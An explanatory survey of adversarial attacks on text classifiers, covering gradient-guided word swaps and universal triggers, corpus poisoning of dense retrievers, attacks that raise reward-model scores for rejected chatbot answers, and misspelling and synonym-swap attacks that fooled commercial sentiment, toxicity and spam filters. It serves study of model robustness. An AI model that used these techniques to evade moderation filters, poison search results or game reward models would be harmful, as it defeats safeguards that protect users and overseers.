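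Gil and colleagues report that 42% of the comments lost their toxic label. They counted scores above 0.7 as toxic and scores below 0.3 as non-toxic, so this figure includes comments that only became "uncertain". The result is still strong for an attack that never used Perspective's output to choose its edits. Human annotators judged 87.6% of altered toxic comments to be toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered comments, although the altered ones came from a slightly weaker version of the network.

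### Triggers that work on any text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the same estimate to find a short phrase that causes errors when the attacker adds it to any input. The search starts with a phrase such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts. It then averages the gradient over the batch and looks for the replacement e′ for each trigger word e that minimises

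(e′ − e) · ∇ₑL,

where e and e′ are the words' embeddings and L is the loss for the wrong class that the attacker wants. This is HotFlip's difference of two derivatives in another form, because the derivative for a word's one-hot entry equals the dot product of its embedding and ∇ₑL. The sign is reversed because the attack is targeted and has to lower the loss for the chosen class.

Wallace and colleagues also re-scored the best candidates (for example, the top 20) by their actual loss, which greatly improved the results. They tried the older method of moving the embedding a small step and taking the nearest real word, but it converged more slowly. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on SST. A sentiment classifier labelled 91% of positive sentences correctly without a trigger, 68% with one from the nearest-word method and 9%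 with one from the HotFlip-style search. However, triggers chosen from random words by their actual loss lowered the accuracy to 11%, so the gradient added little in this case.

That comparison allowed triggers such as "sucks lifeless lifeless", which add negative content to a positive review. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by banning sentiment words, and found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered an LSTM's accuracy on positive SST sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%. The phrase is meaningless, so the correct label stays the same, but any reader would notice it. Arockiaraj and colleagues searched for more natural phrases and found "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which reads better but again adds a negative opinion.

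When the researchers put the single word "nobody" in front of the second sentence of each SNLI pair, one model classified 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. The accuracy of another model, which they had not used in the search, fell from 90.88% to 0.50% on such pairs.

The dataset seems to be part of the cause. "Nobody" has the strongest statistical association with the contradiction label of any word in the second sentences. Words chosen only for this association also worked, and "no" lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%. The SNLI result is less convincing as an adversarial attack, though, because putting "nobody" in front of a sentence could make a human reader see a contradiction too.

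### Retrievers and reward models

Much of the recent work with HotFlip targets search systems. A dense retriever converts queries and documents to vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. An attacker can plant a document and use HotFlip to make its vector similar to those of as many queries as possible. *CamoDocs* (2026) still uses a HotFlip-style estimate for this purpose.

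Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, describe the usual procedure. It starts with a 50-token passage and repeats the following steps up to 5,000 times:

1. Pick a random position in the passage.
2. Use the gradient to find the 100 most promising tokens for that position.
3. Compute the actual similarity to the queries for each of them.
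4. Keep the best replacement if it improves on the current passage.

Li and colleagues cut the time needed to make each passage from four hours to 15 minutes by replacing each batch of queries with its average vector. They added 50 such passages to a collection of about 2.7 million. At least one of the 50 appeared in the top 20 results for 99.4% of new queries with the retriever Contriever, but for only 12.0% with another retriever, DPR. Passages made for one retriever also worked poorly against others.

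Newer retrievers appear to resist this attack better. In a similar test, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports a success rate of 94.8% against a version of Contriever, but only 0.0% to 20.7% against six retrievers built on large language models. The attack produced gibberish in a mixture of languages, so a fluency requirement does not explain the lower rates.

Such low figures may partly reflect a limited search. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that models can look more robust than they are when the attacker has a small budget. When allowed up to 512 steps, with 256 candidates scored exactly at each step, HotFlip swaps always moved an irrelevant passage to the top of a BERT-based retriever's results, after about 16 steps on average. This task was easier than planting a passage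 for many unseen queries, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

Tamber and colleagues also attacked reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. HotFlip swaps gave a rejected answer a higher score than the preferred one in 95.3% of cases, taking about 94 steps on average. Researchers have used similar gradient-guided swaps to find prompts that make chat models produce harmful answers.

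Tamber and colleagues warn against focusing on attacks of this kind, because simpler ones can work as well. When a masked language model proposed the swaps, the attack on the reward models succeeded in 99.3% of cases and took about half as many steps, without access to the target's parameters.

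## How do misspellings fool a classifier that can only be queried?

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can still find the words a classifier depends on by changing one word at a time and comparing the scores it returns. DeepWordBug does this for every word in a text and then misspells the words that matter most. TextBugger, which appeared later in 2018, builds on the same idea but tests several edits to each word before choosing one. It fooled the sentiment services of Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon on most of the film reviews they had classified correctly.

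### Ranking words with queries alone

DeepWordBug needs the model's score for the correct class, written F below. Gao and colleagues propose four formulas for the importance of the word xᵢ in a text of n words:

- Replace-1 score: F(x₁ … xᵢ … xₙ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ′ … xₙ), where xᵢ′ is a string that the model does not know
- Temporal head score: F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)
- Temporal tail score: F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ)
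- Combined score: head score + λ × tail score, where λ is a weight that the attacker chooses

The Replace-1 score measures how much F falls when an unknown string replaces the word. The temporal head score measures what the word adds to the words before it, and the temporal tail score measures what it adds to the words after it. Gao and colleagues designed these two temporal scores for recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which process a text in order.

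Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly rates the review "hardly a dull moment" as positive, with a score of 0.80, and gives an empty text 0.50. These scores and the others in this table are invented.

| Word | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hardly | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 | 0.55 |
| a | 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 | 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.00 | 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.00 | 0.00 |
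| dull | 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25 | 0.15 − 0.55 = −0.40 | −0.15 |
| moment | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15 | 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 | 0.20 |

The head score ranks "hardly" last because it compares "hardly" with an empty text, before "dull" has appeared. The other three formulas rank it first. If the attacker misspells "hardly" as "hradly", the positive score falls to 0.20 and the model labels the review negative, although a reader would still take the review as praise.

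Ranking the words takes about one query per word, or two for the combined score. Gao and colleagues note that a recurrent network can compute all the head scores in a single pass, but an attacker who sees only the final output has to submit each shortened text separately.

### How a typo hides a word

Once DeepWordBug has ranked the words, it misspells them in that order. Gao and colleagues offer four random edits:

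| Edit | "Artist" becomes | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute a letter | Arxist | 1 |
| Delete a letter | Artst | 1 |
| Insert a letter | Articst | 1 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Artsit | 2 |

The attacker sets a maximum total edit distance, and DeepWordBug keeps misspelling words until it reaches that limit. It does not query the model again between edits, so it continues even if the first typo has already changed the prediction.

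A word-level model maps "Artsit" to the unknown token, as it would a random string of letters. A subtle typo therefore removes the word from the model's input as completely as an obvious one, so the attacker can choose the typo that is easiest to read. Gao and colleagues cite psychologists who found that swapped letters slowed readers by only about 11%.

The Replace-1 score suits word-level models well because it replaces a word with the unknown token, just as a misspelling does. It therefore measures the exact effect of the first misspelling. The scores become less reliable with each further edit because the rest of the text has changed.

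In tests on AG's News, the choice of edit made little difference, except for swapping. Each swap uses two units of edit distance, so the attack can change only half as many words. Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the model's dictionary from 5,000 to 20,000 words, which had very little effect.

A typo can fail to hide a word if it produces another real word. Gao and colleagues consider this unlikely because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a typical dictionary has no more than 30,000 words. That comparison understates the risk because a typo is closer to a real word than a random string is, and short words often closely resemble other words. For example, swapping two letters turns "form" into "from".

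The unknown token may also favour one class. In a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, 70% of the unknown tokens occurred in spam. Misspelling words in a legitimate email therefore hides evidence that it is legitimate and adds apparent evidence that it is spam.

Gao and colleagues show an attack on a legitimate email that asks about mapping a gas system in east Texas. The attack raised the email's spam score from 0.00 to 1.00, but it misspelled 14 of the 23 words, producing phrases such as "tp hte caethage curve". In a spam email about refinancing, only two typos ("nwes" and "thuosands") lowered the spam score from 1.00 to 0.14.

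### Results on eight datasets

In the extended version of their paper, Gao and colleagues attacked a word-level bidirectional LSTM and a nine-layer character-level CNN, with a maximum edit distance of 30. They used AG's News, the Enron emails, DBPedia encyclopedia entries (14 classes), Yahoo! Answers questions (ten topics), and Amazon and Yelp reviews. The "Full" review datasets have five ratings, while the "Polarity" datasets have only positive and negative.

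They compared their formulas with two baselines, one that picked words or characters at random and one that picked those with the largest gradients. The edit was always a substitution, so any difference comes from the ranking. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the formula with the best average for each model.

| Dataset | LSTM: original | Random | Gradient | Tail score | CNN: original | Random | Gradient | Replace-1 |
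|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 90.5 | 89.3 | 48.5 | 21.3 | 90.0 | 82.4 | 62.3 | 30.8 |
| Amazon Full | 62.0 | 61.1 | 55.7 | 17.0 | 61.1 | 51.0 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| Amazon Polarity | 95.5 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 42.6 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 84.3 | 46.4 |
| DBPedia | 98.7 | 95.2 | 74.4 | 28.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 92.9 | 74.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 73.4 | 65.7 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 71.0 | 52.2 | 43.5 | 30.0 |
| Yelp Full | 64.7 | 60.9 | 53.2 | 20.8 | 63.5 | 52.6 | 45.7 | 27.6 |
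| Yelp Polarity | 95.9 | 95.4 | 88.4 | 34.5 | 95.3 | 91.2 | 84.8 | 42.8 |
| Enron | 96.4 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 76.4 |

Choosing words by the tail score lowered the LSTM's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value, compared with 6.8% for random choice and 16.5% for the gradient baseline. Against the CNN, Replace-1 lowered accuracy by an average of 48.6%, compared with 11.0% and 22.1% for the same baselines. On the two-class datasets, the LSTM's accuracy fell below 50%. Hiding all the evidence would have left it at about 50%, so the remaining words, or the unknown tokens themselves, must often have favored the wrong class.

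Two of the figures for the gradient baseline contradict each other. Gao and colleagues list the LSTM's fall from 90.5% to 48.5% on AG's News as a decrease of 10.13%, but a fall of that size is a decrease of 46.4%. The same 10.13% appears in the next row, where it is right, so it may be a copying error. If so, the baseline's average decrease rises from 16.5% to 21.0%, which is still far below 68%. If the 10.13% is right instead, the accuracy after the attack should be about 81.3%, not 48.5%. Their IEEE workshop version doesn't show which figure is wrong, because it covers only IMDB and Enron.

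Queries beat gradients here because Replace-1 measures the effect of the unknown token directly, while a gradient gives a rough estimate of it. The baseline also used gradients only to decide where to edit, whereas HotFlip uses them to choose the new character too. These results therefore do not show that DeepWordBug is stronger than a good white-box attack.

Misspelling randomly chosen words lowered accuracy most for the LSTM on Enron, where it was more effective than the gradient baseline. The link between unknown tokens and spam would explain this, because any typo would then push an email toward the spam class.

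A maximum edit distance of 30 is generous for short texts. Against the LSTM, it allows 30 misspelled words, and the AG's News items averaged only 40.6 words. The random baseline lowered the model's accuracy by barely one percentage point, which seems unlikely if it misspelled three quarters of the words in each item, so it may have changed fewer words than the limit allowed.

The published results on long film reviews are more convincing. Gao and colleagues report that accuracy on IMDB fell from 87% to 26% with 20 misspelled words in reviews that averaged about 216 words. The corresponding fall on Enron was from 99% to 40%.

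Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, object that too many misspellings may irreversibly change a text's meaning. Their attack uses a network that rewrites text with both paraphrases and misspellings. They first trained it on examples of each, so that it might learn to turn "movie was good" into "film is gud". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for fooling the target model, making few changes and preserving the text's meaning.

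On Enron, the classifier gave the wrong class a probability above 0.9 for about 90% of DeepWordBug's successful adversarial examples. Letting it refuse to classify texts when it was unsure would therefore not have stopped the attack.

### Why character-level models fail too

A character-level CNN has no unknown token, and developers often choose one expecting it to cope with misspellings. To attack such a model, DeepWordBug scores each character instead of each word and replaces the most important characters with spaces. In a news item about a Saudi trial, replacing one letter in "could" and one in "reform" changed the prediction from World with 82% confidence to Science/Technology with 81%. In another item, replacing three of the full stops in two mentions of "U.N." changed the prediction from World to Sports.

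Gao and colleagues argue that neural models do not capture how similar two spellings of a word are. The CNN's design may explain why. Its filters respond to particular runs of characters, and replacing the "o" in "reform" with a space leaves "ref" and "rm", which may match none of the runs that identified the word. Few such fragments appear in the training data, so the model learns little that would connect them to "reform".

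A single edit still seems to do less damage to the CNN than to the LSTM. With the same maximum edit distance, the CNN kept 74.9% accuracy on DBPedia, and the LSTM kept 28.5%. The temporal scores also worked much worse on the CNN, where the head score was no better than random choice. The temporal scores measure a character's effect on a shortened text, which may be a poor guide to its effect on the full text.

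### TextBugger chooses among five edits

DeepWordBug picks its typos at random. TextBugger tries five kinds of edit on each word and keeps the one that lowers the score for the correct class most. *TextBugger* illustrates them with "foolish":

| Edit | "Foolish" becomes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | f oolish | Puts a space inside the word |
| Delete | folish | Removes a letter other than the first or last |
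| Swap | fooilsh | Swaps two neighbouring letters, but not the first or last |
| Substitute a character | fo0lish | Uses a look-alike ("0" for "o") or a neighbouring key |
| Substitute a word | silly | Uses one of the word's five nearest neighbours in an embedding space |

The paper inserts spaces only into words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might split into two real words. Its example, "foolish", has seven letters, however.

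The researchers knew that some embeddings place "worst" close to "better", so they took word substitutes from GloVe, word vectors trained on a large body of web text. They say this guarantees a similar meaning, but GloVe also learns from which words occur together, so it can have the same problem. In one example, the attack replaced "hell" with "helled", which is not a synonym. In another, it only changed "no" to "No". The researchers suspect that the embeddings treat capitalised words as separate entries.

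In the white-box version, TextBugger ranks the words by

Cᵢ = ∂F_y(x)/∂xᵢ,

where F_y is the model's confidence in the correct class y and xᵢ is the i-th word. These derivatives come from the Jacobian matrix, which holds the derivative of every class's confidence with respect to every word. TextBugger then edits the words in order until the prediction changes. It gives up if the sentence similarity score between the original and altered texts falls to 0.8 or below.

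The black-box version cannot compute derivatives and ranks sentences before words:

1. It submits each sentence on its own and discards those that the model assigns to a different class from the whole text.
2. It sorts the remaining sentences by the model's confidence.
3. Starting with the top sentence, it deletes each word in turn and measures the fall in confidence.
4. It edits the words in that order, testing the five edits on each, and goes on to the next sentence if necessary.

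Ranking the sentences first saves queries on long texts. Suppose a review has ten sentences of 20 words each. DeepWordBug needs 201 queries to compute all the Replace-1 scores. TextBugger needs ten queries for the sentences and 20 for the words in the top sentence. Editing four words at about five queries each brings its total to about 50. *TextBugger* describes the number of queries as sub-linear in the length of the text, but the attack still submits every sentence, so the number grows in proportion to the number of sentences, though more slowly than with DeepWordBug.

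### Offline models

The researchers first ran the white-box attack on models they had trained themselves. They used MR, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The table gives the attack success rate, with the perturbation rate in brackets.

| Model | MR | IMDB | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% (6.1%) | 95.2% (4.9%) | 92.3% (10.3%) |
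| CNN | 85.1% (9.8%) | 90.5% (4.2%) | 82.5% (10.8%) |
| LSTM | 80.2% (10.2%) | 86.7% (6.9%) | 94.8% (9.5%) |

Random changes to 10% of the words succeeded at most 2.7% of the time. Two attacks that shifted the word embeddings and then substituted the nearest real words succeeded between 23.9% and 41.1% of the time. *TextBugger* concludes that the linear model (logistic regression) was easier to fool than the neural networks, but this holds only for the film reviews, since the LSTM was the most vulnerable model on toxic comments.

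### Commercial services in 2018

The black-box experiments tested whether these attacks worked on commercial services available at the time. For each service, the table gives the success rate and the average time to attack one text.

| Service | DeepWordBug, IMDB | TextBugger, IMDB | DeepWordBug, MR | TextBugger, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 43.6%, 267 s | 70.1%, 33 s | 67.3%, 35 s | 86.9%, 14 s |
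| IBM Watson | 34.5%, 691 s | 97.1%, 99 s | 70.8%, 150 s | 98.8%, 44 s |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3%, 182 s | 100%, 23 s | 71.3%, 44 s | 96.8%, 12 s |
| Amazon AWS | 68.1%, 44 s | 100%, 4.6 s | 69.1%, 40 s | 95.7%, 3.3 s |

On IMDB, TextBugger was seven to ten times faster than DeepWordBug. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words, while TextBugger changed from 1.2% against Amazon's classifier to 8.6% against IBM's. The 1.2% amounts to two or three words in an average review. In one negative review, two look-alike characters and a space inside "weak" changed Amazon's prediction from 100% negative to 89% positive.

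Some of the details in *TextBugger* are unreliable. For example, it gives the perturbation rate for Azure on MR as 4.2% in one place and 7% in another. The gap between the two attacks is much too large for this to affect the comparison, but small differences between services may mean little.

Testing each edit probably helped because an attacker did not know how a service converted text to numbers. The conference slides for *TextBugger* report that Azure and Amazon were sensitive to inserted spaces, and IBM Watson to substituted characters. An attacker could therefore find a service's weakness from its scores, whereas DeepWordBug made its typos at random, without using scores to choose them.

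Services that detect toxic comments were harder to fool. TextBugger fooled Google's Perspective on 60.1% of comments, taking an average of 103 seconds, while DeepWordBug fooled it on 33.5%, taking 400 seconds. In one comment, altering two swear words and changing "hell" to "helled" lowered Perspective's toxicity score from 92% to 22%. TextBugger fooled a detector from the company Aylien in 68.4% of cases, but had to change 32% of the words.

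The slides count 15 "real-world online applications", which slightly overstates the total. Two of the 15 tests used fastText, a Facebook library, and the researchers trained one of those two models themselves. They also trained the IBM model for toxic comments. This does not affect the results for the main sentiment services, but those results describe the services as they were in 2018. The researchers reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in their next versions.

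Limiting the number of queries would not have stopped the attack completely. When the researchers made adversarial film reviews with their own models and submitted them to five other systems, including the four services in the table, between 14.5% and 39.5% succeeded.

### Whether readers noticed

The researchers also asked 297 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label original and altered texts. The participants correctly labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. The edits therefore left the sentiment or toxicity clear, though they may have changed other details.

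The participants also marked words that looked wrong. They found 30.1% of TextBugger's edits, compared with 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest edits to spot, and people seldom noticed a "1" in place of an "l". Word swaps were the hardest for people to spot and the hardest for a spelling checker to undo.

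## How does a genetic search find synonym swaps?

The attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in April 2018 uses a genetic algorithm, a search modeled on natural selection. It works on 60 altered versions of a text at once, combines the more successful ones, makes further changes to the results, and repeats. DeepWordBug and TextBugger, by contrast, edit one word after another and never undo an edit. The genetic attack replaces words only with near-synonyms, and it needs the model's class scores but not its gradients. It is a targeted attack, which means it tries to make the model choose one particular wrong class (the target class).

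### Embeddings that separate antonyms

Like TextBugger, the attack uses GloVe word vectors to find swaps, but Alzantot and colleagues first adjusted the vectors by counter-fitting, which moves antonyms apart. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues introduced this method in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) for dialogue systems, which must not offer an expensive restaurant to someone who asked for a cheap one.

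Counter-fitting starts from lists of 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs. It then moves the vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties, where d is one minus the cosine similarity of two words:

- Each antonym pair adds max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two vectors apart until they are at right angles.
- Each synonym pair adds d, which pulls the two vectors together.
- Each pair of close neighbours in the original space adds max(0, d − d₀), where d₀ is their original distance. This discourages them from drifting apart and so preserves what GloVe learned from ordinary text.

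The whole procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Mrkšić and colleagues show its effect on the nearest neighbours of three words:

| Word | Neighbours in GloVe | Neighbours after counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
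| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

Alzantot and colleagues overstate the effect of counter-fitting when they say it ensures that a word's nearest neighbours are synonyms. It removes antonyms from the nearest neighbours of "expensive", but the new list includes the verb "afford", and the list for "British" includes "BBC".

### How the attack swaps one word

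A subroutine called Perturb makes every swap in four steps:

1. Pick a word at random, skipping common articles and prepositions. Words with more neighbours within a distance of 0.5 are more likely to be picked.
2. Find the word's eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, and discard any that are further away than 0.5.
3. Use a language model to score how well each remaining neighbour fits the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
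4. Try each of the four in the text, query the target model, and keep the one that gives the target class the highest probability.

Each swap therefore takes at most four queries. The attack uses no queries to rank the words by importance, but it may change words that hardly affect the prediction.

### From one generation to the next

The search calls Perturb 60 times on the original text, which gives a population of 60 texts with one swap each. A text's fitness is the probability that the target model gives to the target class. If the model assigns the fittest text to that class, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise, it builds a new generation:

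1. Copy the fittest text unchanged.
2. For each of the other 59 places, pick two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness.
3. Make a child by taking the word at each position from one parent or the other, with equal chances (crossover). The positions line up because a swap never changes the number of words.
4. Call Perturb on the child (mutation).

The attack runs for at most 20 generations, or up to about 4,700 queries. It also fails if it has to change more than 20% of the words in a film review or 25% of those in an SNLI sentence.

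In one example, a reviewer complains that a film had "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The target model rated the review negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack changed the first two uses of "terrible" to "horrific" and the third to "horrifying". It also replaced "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". After these five swaps in about 40 words, the model rated the review positive with 59.8% confidence.

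Alzantot and colleagues do not show the intermediate steps of the search. The generation below uses swaps from their example, but the scores and the population size of four are invented.

| Text | Swap | Positive score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first "terrible" → "horrific" | 0.31 | 28% |
| B | "kids" → "youngsters" | 0.25 | 23% |
| C | "considered" → "regarded" | 0.24 | 22% |
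| D | third "terrible" → "horrifying" | 0.30 | 27% |

No text has reached 0.5, so the attack copies A into the next generation and picks parents for the other three places. Suppose it picks A and B. They differ at two positions, so the child has a one in four chance of getting both swaps and the same chance of getting neither. Say it gets both and scores 0.35. Perturb then picks the second "terrible" and tests four replacements: "horrific" (0.44), "horrible" (0.38), "dreadful" (0.36) and "awful" (0.33). It keeps "horrific", and the child enters the new generation with three swaps and a score of 0.44.

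Crossover can also restore an original word when only one parent has changed it. The search can therefore drop swaps that turn out to be useless, which a greedy attack cannot do.

### Results on long and short texts

The first target was an LSTM with 90% accuracy on IMDB. The genetic attack fooled it on 97% of 1,000 reviews that it had classified correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy baseline that applied Perturb repeatedly to a single text succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. The population helped, but part of the gain may come from trying more texts, since the baseline makes far fewer queries.

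Alzantot and colleagues limited the reviews to 100 words, although the IMDB reviews in their data average 229. A perturbation rate of 14.7% therefore means about 15 replaced words in a 100-word review, and the 20% limit allowed 20.

On SNLI, the attack succeeded on 70% of 500 sentence pairs and changed 23% of the words. It could edit only the second sentence of each pair, which averages nine words, so the 25% limit usually allowed two swaps. For example, "A runner wants to head for the finish line" has only five words that are not articles or prepositions. With eight candidates for each of these words and at most two swaps, at most 680 altered versions are possible, compared with more than 10³⁸ for a 100-word review with 20 swaps. The greedy baseline never succeeded on SNLI within the limit.

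Along with length, the attack's choice of target class may explain the lower success rate. The SNLI model had three classes, and the attack always tried to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse, so changing the prediction to "neutral" did not count. In the runner example, replacing "runner" with "racer" was enough to change the prediction from entailment with 86% confidence to contradiction with 43%.

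Some swaps used the wrong sense of a word. In one SNLI pair, "signs" in "holding up signs of protest" became "signals". Even so, 20 volunteers usually recognised the original sentiment of altered film reviews. Retraining the LSTM on adversarial examples did not make it more robust.

### Synonyms of synonyms

Perturb looks up the neighbours of the word currently in the text, so a later swap can replace an earlier replacement, and the meaning can drift a little further each time. To measure how far such chains could lead, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, grouped all words connected by a chain of neighbours. One group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

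The language model was another weak point because it was so slow that Alzantot and colleagues could give it only one word on either side of the swap. TextAttack, a software library of attacks on text models, still includes the original method, but its developers recommend a faster variant.

Jia and colleagues developed that variant because they needed a strong attack to test a defence. They based the permitted replacements on the original text and allowed only one swap at each position. They also used a faster language model, with six words of context on either side. The median IMDB review still had 10³¹ permitted versions. Over 40 generations of 60 texts each, the attack lowered an LSTM's accuracy to 6.9% and a CNN's from 89% to 7.9%.

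These reviews could be hundreds of words long, and every word with a permitted replacement could change. The altered reviews were sometimes barely English. One reviewer wrote that he couldn't count how many times he had seen a Jim Carrey film, and in the altered version he couldn't count "how period" he had watched it.

### Sememes instead of neighbours

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, from October 2019, changed the source of the replacements and the search method. The replacements come from HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, the smallest units of meaning in linguistics. HowNet lists the sememes for each sense of a word separately. The attack can replace a word with another of the same part of speech if a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. It changes only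 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

This rule produced an average of 13.9 replacements per word on IMDB, compared with 3.4 for the genetic attack's method and 3.6 for WordNet synonyms. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet had no replacements. The counter-fitted embeddings produced "tart", "cake" and the less useful "shoemaker", probably because "cobbler" can mean either a dessert or a person who mends shoes. The sememe rule produced 63 words, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham".

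The researchers argue that words with the same sememes should have the same meaning, but "pie" and "popcorn" share sememes and mean different things. Swapping them is harmless in a film review, where only the sentiment matters, but it could change the correct label in SNLI, where the label can depend on which food a woman is eating.

### How a swarm moves through texts

The attack searches using particle swarm optimisation, which imitates a flock of birds. Each particle has a position and a velocity, and is drawn towards the best position it has found and the best any particle has found. Here, a position is a text, scored by the probability the classifier gives the target class. Because words are discrete, the velocity sets the probability that a word changes.

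The attack starts with 60 particles, each with one random swap, and repeats these steps up to 20 times:

1. Record each particle's best text so far and the best text in the whole swarm. Stop if the model assigns any current text to the target class.
2. Update the velocity for each word.
3. Decide at random whether the particle moves toward its own best text. If it does, it copies each word of that text with a probability that depends on the word's velocity.
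4. Do the same with the swarm's best text.
5. Make another random swap with probability 1 − 2m, where m is the share of words already changed. A text with 10% of its words changed gets another swap 80% of the time.

During the search, a particle's chance of moving toward its own best text falls from 80% to 20%, while its chance of moving toward the swarm's best text rises from 20% to 80%. The particles therefore explore separately at first and gather around the swarm's best text later.

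The velocity rule is

v ← ωv + (1 − ω)(a + b),

where a is 1 if the particle's word matches the word in its own best text and −1 if it does not, b is the same for the swarm's best text, and ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The probability of copying the word is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). The signs look like a misprint. Suppose v is 0, ω is 0.5 and the word matches neither best text. The new velocity is −1, so the chance of copying is 27%, and it would be 73% if the word matched both and copying changed nothing. Reversing the signs would give the expected behaviour.

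### Results against BiLSTM and BERT

The researchers ran both attacks on a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) and on BERT, using texts of 10 to 100 words and changing at most 25% of the words in each. SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The table gives success rates, with perturbation rates in brackets.

| Target model | Attack | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
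| BiLSTM | Genetic | 86.9% (9.8%) | 67.7% (12.0%) | 44.4% (13.3%) |
| BiLSTM | Sememes and swarm | 100.0% (3.7%) | 93.8% (9.1%) | 73.4% (11.7%) |
| BERT | Genetic | 87.5% (7.4%) | 66.2% (10.4%) | 44.3% (13.0%) |
| BERT | Sememes and swarm | 98.7% (3.7%) | 91.2% (8.2%) | 78.9% (11.7%) |

BERT was barely harder to fool than the BiLSTM on film reviews, and on SNLI the swarm attack succeeded more often against BERT than against the BiLSTM. The genetic attack's success rates are lower than the 97% and 70% originally reported, but the target models were different.

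Most of the improvement seems to come from the larger choice of replacements. With greedy search on SST-2, switching from WordNet synonyms to sememes raised the success rate against the BiLSTM from 73.3% to 87.7%. Switching from genetic to swarm search with WordNet synonyms raised it only from 73.0% to 79.2%. Two other combinations have identical results in all six tests, which looks like a copying error, so they don't help separate the effect of the replacements from that of the search method.

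A larger choice of substitutes also risks changing the text's label. When the researchers loosened the genetic attack's limits on distance and language-model score, its success rate against the BiLSTM on SST-2 rose from 67.7% to 90.3%, but the share of altered texts that human judges gave the original label fell from 65.5% to 59.5%. The swarm attack's share was 70.5%, well below the 90% for unaltered sentences. The researchers did not run this check on SNLI, where sememe swaps are most likely to change the label.

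### Searching without scores

Both attacks need class scores to measure fitness. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, showed that a genetic search can work when the model returns only the predicted class. Their attack first makes the model misclassify the text and then makes the text more like the original:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random choices from their 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours, keeping the same part of speech. Stop when the prediction changes, or give up after replacing 30% of the words.
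2. Put original words back for as long as the text stays misclassified, starting with those that do most to restore its similarity to the original.
3. Run a genetic search among misclassified texts, with sentence similarity as the fitness. Mutation tries the original word first and then its other neighbours.

Lowd and Meek's spam attack worked backward in a similar way. Sentence similarity here is the cosine similarity between the two texts' vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that represents a whole text as one vector.

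In tests on BERT with IMDB reviews, the altered texts differed from the originals in 20.1% of their words after the first stage, 6.0% after the second and 3.1% after the third. The attack succeeded on 98.9% of the reviews. Against an LSTM it succeeded on 99.8% and changed 2.9% of the words. In one example, changing "Highly" to "Exceedingly" in "Highly watchable stuff" made BERT classify the phrase as negative.

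The attack matched the swarm attack with less information, but it chooses from up to 50 replacements per word and can test many texts. The search can mutate each swapped position up to 25 times, trying up to 51 words each time. If ten swaps remain after the second stage, mutation alone could take 12,750 queries. Maheshwary and colleagues took the rival attacks' figures from the original papers, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

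### A genetic attack in 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes GAversary, an attack that still uses the cycle of selection, crossover and mutation from 2018. It stores each altered text as a list of changes, such as "word 2 becomes 'apples'", so storing and combining the texts takes less memory and computation.

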